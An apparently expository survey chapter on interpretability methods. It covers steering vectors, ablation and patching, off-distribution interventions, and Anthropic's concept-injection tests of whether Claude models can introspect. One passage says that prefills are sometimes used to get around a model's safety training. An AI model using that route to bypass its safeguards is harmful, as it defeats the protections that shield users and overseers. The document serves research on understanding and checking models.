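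Walsh and Barkett built a vector from 756 pairs of prompts in the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In each pair, one prompt presented a gain or loss as settled and the other presented it as still open. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along the vector. The settled version scored higher in 91.1% of held-out pairs, and in 80.6% of pairs that asked the model to make a bet or an investment.

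They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. Positive steering strengths pushed the model towards "settled". The table shows the average changes.

| Strength | Wager (francs) | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

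The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly whichever way the vector pointed, so there is no sign that the direction controls them. Walsh and Barkett argue that this also rules out steering that was merely too weak, because negative steering should still have reversed the effect, but noise can easily hide a weak effect. The risk ratings did change sign and fell steadily as the strength increased, although the changes were tiny and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

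Steering also had little effect when Walsh and Barkett gave the model the much easier task of labelling each outcome as realised or paper. The model chose "realised" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at +100 and 12.0% at −100. This test used a slightly different vector, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, if steering barely changes how the model labels the outcome, it is a poor way to test whether the model's wagers depend on that label.

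The unsteered data are more convincing. Pairs that differed more along the vector did not differ more in their wagers (r = 0.07) or risk ratings (r = 0.001). This supports the claim that the model can represent the distinction without using it to choose its wager. Walsh and Barkett limit their conclusion about steering to the one layer and token position they tried.

### When the dose is too strong

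Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a similar gap between reading and steering. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A simple classifier could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly, but did little better than chance when the questions were reworded.

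Zolfaghari then added the difference between the two versions to the model trained on correct answers. An early attempt with fixed strengths had little effect, so the main experiment used strengths of ±1 and ±2 times the average length of the activations. With 60 answers per condition, the error rate of Llama 3.1 was 55% at −2, 78% at −1, 53% without steering, and 80% at both +1 and +2. The error rate did not rise or fall steadily with strength in any of the models. Much of the steered text that Zolfaghari inspected consisted of repeated words or fragments. The automatic scorer still scored this text because it only measured whether an output was closer to the right answer or the wrong one.

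Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion, which seems right. Scaling the steering strength to the activations made it comparable across models, but did not ensure that it was suitable. It was two to four times the relative strength that Sofroniew and colleagues used in their experiments on preferences. Zolfaghari also steered four of the five models at one of the first three layers, where the classifier worked best. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers for steering were between about 35% and 70% of the way through the model, so a layer where information is easy to read may be a poor place to change behaviour.

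### How the source text affects the vector

Steering can also fail because the vector comes from the wrong activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention method the same and changed only the text and token positions from which they derived the vector. For example, to make a model use many emoji, they could record its activations on an instruction to use emoji or on an answer full of them. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was still readable.

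Steering vectors taken from the last token of the instruction prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time, averaged over three models and four kinds of task. Vectors averaged over a finished answer succeeded only 19.8% of the time, even though the answer clearly showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. Tasks such as finding an antonym support this, because activations from just before the answer "small" steered far better than an average over text that already contained it.

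The emotion vectors seem to be an exception, because they were averaged over finished stories and still changed behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that such vectors can work because a text in a certain style contains many points at which the model is about to continue that style, so the average includes some of the useful activations. When they took vectors based on a prompt and its answer and removed the direction found just before the behaviour, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

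They also improved the vector by taking the activation for a prompt that made the target behaviour likely and subtracting the activation for the same final question and unfinished reply without the earlier instruction and examples. This removes what the question and unfinished reply contribute on their own. For vectors based on averages in Gemma 2, the success rate was 86.3% with this method, compared with 60.1% with ordinary negative examples and 28.8% with no subtraction. These rates are for the best layer and strength for each method, so they overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. The advantage of instruction prompts over finished answers still held when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

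There is no simple way to predict whether a steering vector will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the size of the difference between positive and negative activations, so a longer vector does not necessarily steer better.

### The same push for every item

A vector that works on average can still be too imprecise. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied what words imply beyond their literal meaning. "Some" usually suggests "not all", but "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho built a vector from the difference between sentences that stated the implied meaning and sentences with the stronger word, then applied it to 121 word pairs in four models.

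When Cho steered every pair with the same strength, the implied meaning became much more common, but the differences between words disappeared. The rank correlation between the original and steered preferences was between −0.02 and 0.05. When Cho instead gave each pair one of five strengths, with larger ones for words that carry stronger implications, the correlation rose to between 0.27 and 0.39.

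Cho concludes that the models encode these differences between words. The evidence is limited, because Cho assigned the strengths in advance and so supplied part of the order that the steering then recovered. Cho also didn't have the models generate steered text, but added the vector to stored activations and checked whether the result was more similar to the sentence with the implied meaning or to the one with the stronger word. Since the vector points from the second sentence towards the first, adding enough of it will bring almost any sentence closer to the implied meaning, regardless of how the model would have interpreted it.

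## What a measured causal effect leaves undetermined

A successful steering or ablation experiment shows that changing some of a model's internal values changed its output. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the model represents honesty along a certain direction or retrieves a fact in a certain attention head. Several mechanisms can produce the same measured effect, so these claims need further evidence.

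### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the causal ladder. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, using refusal as their example.

At the level of association, researchers ask whether the activations at some layer differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. If they do, researchers can read refusal from that layer, but the model may not use that information. At the level of intervention, they change the activations and measure how often the model refuses. A higher rate shows that the intervention works on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new tricks for getting harmful answers. At the level of counterfactuals, they ask what change to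 the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered with harmful instructions.

Researchers can find out what a specified change to a model's internal numbers would have done by making the change and rerunning the model on the same prompt. A counterfactual about a concept is harder to check. For example, to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers need to know which change in the numbers amounts to recognising harm, and what to hold fixed when they make it.

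Even the first two levels can give very different results. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models, which score replies during a language model's post-training. It compared each component's direct contribution to the score with how far the score moved when that component was patched. On one pair of replies, the last MLP contributed the most (5.60 units) but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31 units. Over three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Six pairs are too few for precise estimates, but direct contribution was clearly a poor predictor of the effect of patching. The first MLP's large effect is also hard to interpret, because every later layer depends on its output.

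Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half used wording that readers could take to claim more than the evidence supports, such as saying that a component "encodes" something after a patching experiment. Some researchers may use such verbs loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording rather than the share of wrong findings.

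### A control handle or the model's own variable

Suppose that adding a vector v makes a model refuse more often, and that larger doses have larger effects. Joshi and colleagues would then call v a control handle for refusal. The model represents refusal along v only if v also corresponds to a variable that the model itself computes and uses to determine whether to refuse. The vector might instead mix several concepts, or work through a route that the model does not use on ordinary prompts.

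Many different vectors can also change the output equally well. Suppose the later layers ignore the middle number of the activation. The "bread" vector (1, 0, −1) from the first section then has the same effect on the output as (1, 5, −1), although their cosine is only 0.27. An experiment that measures only the output cannot show which of them, if either, matches the variable the model itself uses.

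Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that a steering vector has infinitely many equivalents whenever changes along some direction have no effect on the later layers' output. The proof assumes that the output responds linearly to small changes in the activations. It also applies to each prompt separately, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

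Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. The text changed little, with an average standardised difference of 0.12 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. But random vectors of length 1, as these were, would barely alter the direction of a much longer steering vector. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. One pair pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but led to similar sentiment scores, which would also happen if neither vector affected sentiment much.

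A vector that detects a concept can suppress it when added to the model. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, built difference-of-means vectors for individual attention heads. Some were very good at separating texts that showed a concept from texts that did not, but adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more. The researchers found such vectors in three models and for five concepts.

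Torop and colleagues could predict which vectors were inverted without generating any text, by checking whether steering pushed later heads towards the concept or away from it. Reversing the sign of those vectors improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments. A head that acts as a counterweight could produce this pattern, but they use the later heads' response to diagnose inversion, not to explain it.

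Joshi and colleagues describe evidence that would help to show that v is more than a means of controlling refusal. The vector should work on kinds of prompt not used to build it, and it should change refusal while leaving most other behaviour alone. Ideally, researchers would also have a causal model of the computation, for example one in which the language model first classifies a request as harmful or harmless and then refuses or complies accordingly. If v encodes that classification, copying its value from another prompt should affect refusal as the causal model predicts, even in combination with other interventions. It also helps if a vector's activity on ordinary text predicts the effect of steering with it, as it did for the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

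Someone who only wants a model to refuse more often may not care about the difference between a handle and a variable. Neel Nanda and others argue that interpretability should be judged by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts supports conclusions about other prompts only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first set and fail on the others. The difference therefore matters most when a vector has to work in situations that nobody has tested.

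### When either part suffices and when both are needed

How a model's parts combine affects what an ablation can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider two parts, A and B, that feed into a third. In the table, 1 means that a part works normally or that the model produces the behaviour.

| A | B | Behaviour if either part suffices (OR) | Behaviour if both are needed (AND) |
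|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ablation study starts with both parts working. In the OR circuit, ablating A alone or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the AND circuit, ablating either part stops the behaviour, so one researcher might locate the behaviour in A and another in B, on equally good evidence.

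Patching can also start from a run that does not produce the behaviour, with the researcher copying in one activation from a run that does. This is called denoising, and copying in the other direction is called noising. In an OR circuit, where either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, denoising either part restores it, so each part looks like the behaviour's location. In an AND circuit, which needs both parts, denoising only one does nothing.

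*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections in GPT-2 Small. It assigned connections that mattered only under noising to AND gates, those that mattered only under denoising to OR gates, and those that mattered under both to adders, where each input makes its own contribution. On the name-mover task, removing one connection from an OR gate changed little, while removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two.

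The OR result partly follows from the method, because noising had already found little effect for those connections. Better evidence is that the OR gates almost always joined parts to which earlier work had assigned the same function, whereas the AND gates usually joined parts with different functions. The labels also depend on the cutoffs the researchers choose. If noising picks out many more connections than denoising, the method mislabels some adders as AND gates, so Chen and colleagues kept the two sets equal in size.

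Real components are rarely pure gates. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups tend to compensate only partly, so an ablation usually still has a visible effect. When a backup compensates fully, researchers have to ablate several components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still lists as a limitation of these methods that a circuit may capture only part of the computation.

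### Necessary and sufficient parts with no special role

A part can be both necessary and sufficient for an answer without computing it. The activation after the last layer, at the last position, determines the next token. Copying it from another prompt's run always gives that prompt's next token, and destroying it ruins the prediction. Both results hold for every task, so they don't show how the model does any particular one. To learn what a part normally does, researchers also need to know which inputs change its output and how later components use that output.

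Patching also misses components that behave the same way in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with the person, but it will miss those that make the model answer with a country, since they do the same thing in both runs.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

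Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in early home computers and games consoles that engineers fully understand. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and losing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were each necessary for one or two games.

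Jonas and Kording found individual transistors in a chip that, when disabled, stopped only Donkey Kong among the games tested. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these transistors are specific to that game. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, and the games differ in which of these functions they need. A transistor that Donkey Kong needs might well be necessary for some other game too. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

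Recording the chip's activity also gave misleading results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but the researchers knew from the chip's design that the ones they examined were not directly related to brightness.

The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some people at a workshop accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have backup circuits, respond variably to the same situation, and change their connections as they learn. They also evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip and kept its hardware separate from its software. Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences and advise caution in generalising from the chip to the brain.

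A language model is like the brain in that training shaped it and other components often compensate for a lesion, but like the chip, it can give the same output every time and its weights normally stay fixed while it runs. The objection about redundancy does not help the lesion method, because backups make it harder to infer what a part does from the effect of losing it. In that respect, the chip was the easier case.

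Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers to test methods on trained networks, partly because nobody knows in advance how they work. Researchers who already know how a system works may credit a method with insights that came from their own knowledge. Lindsay would judge a method by whether it leads to hypotheses that survive new experiments. For a language model, this could mean predicting the effect of an untried intervention, which is a stricter test than explaining a known effect.

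### States that the model does not reach by itself

All of these inferences become weaker if an intervention puts the model into an off-distribution state, one that it does not reach on ordinary inputs. This can happen even if every number comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations for some kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single numbers in this way eventually leaves the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

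Besides the mean-difference shifts mentioned in the first section, they found such departures in real models with two other common methods: reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search, which learns directions for a proposed variable and swaps its value between runs. Stronger interventions probably cause larger departures, and some published experiments multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15.

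Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the claim under test. If the later layers don't use a number, or depend only on whether it is positive, an unusual value may not affect the output. The same divergence could still mislead a researcher who is testing a claim about what happens in the layers between.

A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. Grant and colleagues show this in a tiny network that outputs "A" if any of its three units is active and "B" otherwise. The mean difference between its A and B inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows of the table show the result of adding it to each B input.

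| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

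The vector changes the answer to A for both B inputs, but through different units. With the second B input, the network uses unit 1, as it does for a real A input. With the first, it uses unit 3, which no natural input activates. Unit 3 adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and outputs zero if the result is negative. Here it computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) = 0.5, and it is active only because the last number has become negative. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this difference and consider the experiment a complete success.

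A divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which depends partly on a number from the context. A value below 1 never produces C without the intervention, but any value above 0.75 does after the intervention on the first B input. Researchers who tried only values below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, and might think the intervention was safe.

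As a remedy, Grant and colleagues change how distributed alignment search learns its directions. They average natural activations that have the intended combination of values, and penalise interventions that produce activations far from this average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the interventions' accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. In a related test, the interventions transferred better to classes left out of training.

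This method needs natural examples of the intended state, and the evidence that it improves transfer comes only from simple artificial tasks. A smaller distance also does not guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive. The method reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. To separate them, Nadaf's software flags patched activations far from the natural range and classes them as pernicious if their effect is large and harmless if it is small. But a change that matters only in other contexts would be classed as harmless. For now, researchers can report how far their interventions move the activations and repeat the interventions in varied contexts.

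### What each design supports

The table lists what a positive result from each design supports and a control that would strengthen that result. Concept injection also needs a control for causal bypassing, in which a self-report is correct but does not depend on the state it describes.

| Design | Claim that a positive result supports | Control that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a concept from activations | The activations carry information about the concept | Change that information and check whether behaviour changes as predicted |
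| Ablation or noising | The behaviour depends on this activity, given the replacement value and prompts | Try other replacement values and intermediate doses, and ablate possible backups together |
| Crossed lesions | One shared resource cannot explain both deficits | Match the lesions for general damage and use new tasks |
| Denoising | The copied activation is enough to restore the behaviour for these pairs of prompts | Add noising, and use pairs that differ in other ways |
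| Steering | The vector is a control handle at these doses and on these prompts | Compare several random vectors, test new prompts and other abilities, and measure the distance from natural activations |
| Concept injection | The injection changes what the model reports about itself | Ask unrelated questions under the same injection, and test whether the report depends on the state it describes |

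## The first concept-injection experiments on Claude

A language model will usually give a fluent answer when asked what it is thinking about. The answer is poor evidence about the model's internal state, because the model's training text contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, and the model can imitate these without using any information about itself. Researchers call such a made-up answer a confabulation. Further questions don't solve the problem, because the model can make up answers to those too.

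Introspection, the ability to observe one's own mental states, is contested even in people. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some philosophers and psychologists link it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. Lindsey leaves open whether a model has subjective experience and asks only whether the model's reports about its internal state are ever correct because of that state.

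The study, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, used concept injection to put the model in a known internal state, so that researchers could check the model's report against it. If they had added the vector for "bread", for example, a correct report would mention bread. Penfield could not check his patients' reports in this way because he had no record of the events they described.

Most earlier research on self-knowledge in models did not examine activations. Some researchers, for example, asked models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modelling, and reserves the word "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states.

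### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The table gives an example of a report that fails each one.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the internal state correctly | A model claims to know something that it does not know |
| Grounding | The report depends causally on that state | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because it learned to say so in training |
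| Internality | The model does not infer the state from its own output | A model steered towards a topic notices its obsession after writing a few sentences about it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state internally before or while reporting it | A model with an induced impulse to say "love" begins with "I am thinking about" and then adds "love" |

Each of these examples meets all the criteria above it in the table. The report about love is accurate, depends on the induced state and does not rely on earlier output, but the model recognises nothing about itself until it finishes the sentence. The fourth criterion therefore requires a second-order representation, something like "a thought about love", in addition to the impulse to say the word.

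Lindsey does not demonstrate such a representation directly and calls this an important limitation. The indirect evidence comes from the form of the question. A model with an impulse to say "love" can use the word to complete the sentence "I am thinking about", but the impulse alone does not let it answer whether it notices an unexpected thought. Lindsey argues that if the model says "yes" with the injection and "no" without it, it must have registered something about its state, perhaps only that the state was unusual. The argument fails if the injection makes "yes" more likely for some other reason, so it depends heavily on the controls.

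### The injected-thought test

The main test had five steps:

1. The prompt presents the user as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
2. Lindsey chose 50 words at random, including "dust", "poetry", "bread" and "xylophones". The baseline for each vector was the average activation for 100 other words.
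3. On each injection trial, Lindsey added one vector at the layer it came from.
4. Lindsey repeated this at layers spaced evenly through the model and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination.
5. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, say that the model had noticed an injected thought, and correctly identify the concept.

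The grading rule also required the model to report the detection before, or together with, its first mention of the concept. Otherwise the model could have discovered the concept by reading its own text, which would violate the internality criterion. This happened in some trials with injections in late layers. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", the model first denied any injection and then continued, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters – wait, that's odd." The model then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters, but the trial counted as a failure.

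In one successful trial with the injected concept "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought, mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper, and said the thought felt artificially placed. The experiment can confirm that the model detected the injection and identified the concept, but not that the thought felt artificially placed. The model may have invented that description to fit the prompt.

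At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials (about 10 of 50), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. In 100 control trials without a vector, neither it nor any other publicly released model in the study reported an injection. The 20% estimate is probably slightly too high because it comes from the best of many settings, but chance can't explain the gap between injection and control trials.

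Success peaked when Lindsey injected concepts about two-thirds of the way through the model. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without detecting an injection. Changing the layer also changed the vector, so the peak does not show where the model detects injections. Success could be low at a layer because that layer represents the concept poorly or because too few layers remain to process it.

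Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. The model usually didn't notice weaker injections. It also missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, and sometimes a concept affected its reply even though it denied detecting it. For example, when "ocean" was injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

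At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the reply. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables" it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as if it were a person. Lindsey compares this to brain damage. Even stronger injections often produced garbled text, so the usable range of strengths is narrow, and it varies by concept.

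A separate comparison used 50 concept vectors each for famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Claude Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

### Testing for a push towards "yes"

One alternative explanation is yes-bias, a general shift towards affirmative answers. To test for it, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were factual, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", and half were about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" The injections did not increase the rate of affirmative answers.

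This is good evidence against a strong yes-bias, but a weaker one could have gone unnoticed because many of the questions are easy. Suppose that, without an injection, the model says "yes" to the injected-thought question 3% of the time, which is consistent with no false positives in 100 trials, and to the penguin question 0.1% of the time. If the vector multiplies the odds of "yes" by eight, the first rate rises to about 20%, but the second stays below 1%. The bias could then be mistaken for detection of the injected thought because it would have little visible effect on the penguin question.

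Lindsey also asked the model "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without telling it about injections. Injecting a concept raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two replies suggested awareness of the concept. After an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described architectural spaces layered within its processing, and after an injection of "memories", it described different textures of remembering.

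Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt makes detection more likely. That may be right, but the other 19 or so affirmative answers need an explanation too. This experiment can't show whether the model noticed a disturbance without being able to tell what it was, or whether the injection pushed it towards "yes" on a question it was unsure about.

Derek Shiller, whom Lindsey credits with inspiring one of the study's controls, reran several such experiments on a wide range of models. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), he calls the first year's results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

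### Random vectors and a free choice of concept

Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors of the same length, which suggests that the model was not responding only to the size of the disturbance. The model detected random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. This comparison understates the difference, because the model also had to identify the concept vectors, while random vectors have no correct name and only had to be detected.

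The direction therefore matters, but it does not have to correspond to a recognisable concept. Lindsey also tried subtracting concept vectors. Subtracting "bread" produces no obvious concept, because the baseline is an average over 100 unrelated words. Even so, at a strength of 4 these reversed vectors were about as effective as the originals. With both random and reversed vectors, the model named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words but may still have detected a real disturbance.

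The vector may also lead the model to plan a reply that lets it mention the concept. Claiming to detect an injected thought would be the easiest way to do this, since the original prompt then asks what the thought is about. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model had to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention "dust" after either answer, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, so planning is unlikely to be the main explanation.

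Simpler questions provide weaker evidence. When Lindsey asked "What are you thinking about?", Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models did. But a model can name the concept simply because the injection makes it more likely to say the word, as in the example of "love".

### How the model names the concept

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a follow-up Anthropic published in July 2026, looked more closely at how a model identifies an injected concept. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without any injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was also one of the two most common false positives in Lindsey's tests of a variant of Claude Opus 4.

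The researchers then split each concept vector into two parts. One part consisted of directions that, on average over a thousand prompts, make the model more likely to say particular words, either immediately or later in the text. This part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. Injecting it while the model read the question led the model to name the concept nearly as often as injecting the direction for the word itself. The remaining part, about 93% of the variance, produced few correct reports even when injected at several times the strength.

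The remaining part might have had an indirect effect if later layers used it to compute the word. To test this, the researchers held the relevant word directions at their normal values in every layer, and almost all of the effect disappeared.

The small part resembles a push to say the word, as critics of concept injection would expect, but it works only in the right context. When the researchers injected "lightning", the word became likely at the point where the reply had to name the thought, but not earlier. The experiment explains how the model names a concept, but not how it detects an injection, because the researchers had written the model's claim to have detected one.

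### Telling thoughts from text

A concept vector comes from activations on a prompt that contains the word for the concept, so injecting it might make the model behave as if it had read that word. To test this, Lindsey gave the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", only at that sentence's tokens. In one run, the model had to say immediately what word it thought about when it read the sentence. In another, with the same injection, it had to repeat the sentence.

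The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words. The model's repetition had to match the sentence exactly. To grade the answer about the injected word, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the most closely related word from a list of ten that included the injected one. A random answer would therefore be correct 10% of the time. All the tested models gave both correct answers well above the chance rate, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey left out two model variants that did not follow the required answer format. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two-thirds of the way through the model.

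The model could retrieve either the text or the injected concept from the same positions, depending on the question, so the injection did not simply overwrite the sentence. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because later layers normally hold more abstract information than the words themselves. He regards the result only as proof that the ability exists. The Opus models performed substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

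It is also unclear whether the model treats the concept as its own thought. Because the question is what word the line brings to mind, a model could answer "bread" simply because the injection made the line seem related to bread. This would require access to the altered activations, but not awareness that they are the model's own.

### Disowning words that the model did not choose

On some systems, users can write the beginning of a model's reply, called a prefill. People sometimes use prefills to get around a model's safety training, so it is useful for a model to recognise words it would not have written.

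In this experiment, Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted word, Claude often accepted the word as its own. It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, although in one case it decided its explanation was too strange and withdrew it.

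Lindsey measured how often the model disowned the word across 50 sentence-word pairs, with several controls. Injecting the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone was not enough. Injecting the matching vector only at the later question did not work either, so the concept had to be present before the answer. The model could still repeat the sentence, which shows that the injection had not replaced the text.

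This is stronger evidence than a correct answer to "What are you thinking about?", because an impulse to say "bread" does not explain why the model accepts responsibility for saying it. The most effective layer was slightly more than halfway through Claude Opus 4.1, and the layer that worked best in the first two experiments had no effect here. Lindsey takes this as a sign that different mechanisms are involved.

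According to Lindsey, the model checks the word against a record of what it intended to say. The controls do not fully establish this, because the injection may have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the model now takes the sentence to be about bread, "bread" becomes a sensible answer, which it could accept without consulting any earlier intention. The repetition test does not rule this out, since a model can copy a sentence exactly while associating it with the wrong topic. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recalculating the answer from the text and looking up an earlier intention. Injecting the vector only at the last position before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, could narrow them down.

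### Holding a word in mind

In the last experiment, Lindsey tested whether models could control their own activations, without injecting anything. Lindsey prompted the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", then measured the cosine between the activations on that sentence and the vector for the word, using the vectors for other words as a baseline.

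In every model, the activations matched the word more closely on average when the model had been told to think about it than when it had been told not to. This gap tended to be larger in older models. In most models, the match was above the baseline even when the model had been told not to think about the word. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

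Both instructions contain the word, so its presence can't explain the difference. The word "don't" might explain it, so Lindsey also compared sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". These produced a much smaller difference or none, which suggests that the model was responding to the instruction as well as the wording.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the activations no longer matched the word by the final layer, so the model represented the word without being about to say it. In the Claude 3 models, the match remained above the baseline in the final layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to speak. The experiment does not require introspection as Lindsey defines it, because the model reports nothing about its state.

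The July 2026 follow-up added a condition without any instruction, in which the target concept almost never appeared in the activations. An instruction to ignore the concept made it appear more often, though much less often than an instruction to focus on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares this to how people struggle not to think about a white bear when told not to. It also reports that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may just be a response to the word.

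Arithmetic provides better evidence of control. In an example that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Its activations contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the prompt, so Claude must have calculated them while copying the sentence.

### Differences between models

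Lindsey tested nine publicly released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of them, generally did best in the three injection experiments, which led Lindsey to suggest that introspection may improve as models become more capable. But two closely related models are weak evidence for a trend, and among the other models, capability did not correlate strongly with success in the injected-thought test. The models also differ in many other ways, as Lindsey acknowledges.

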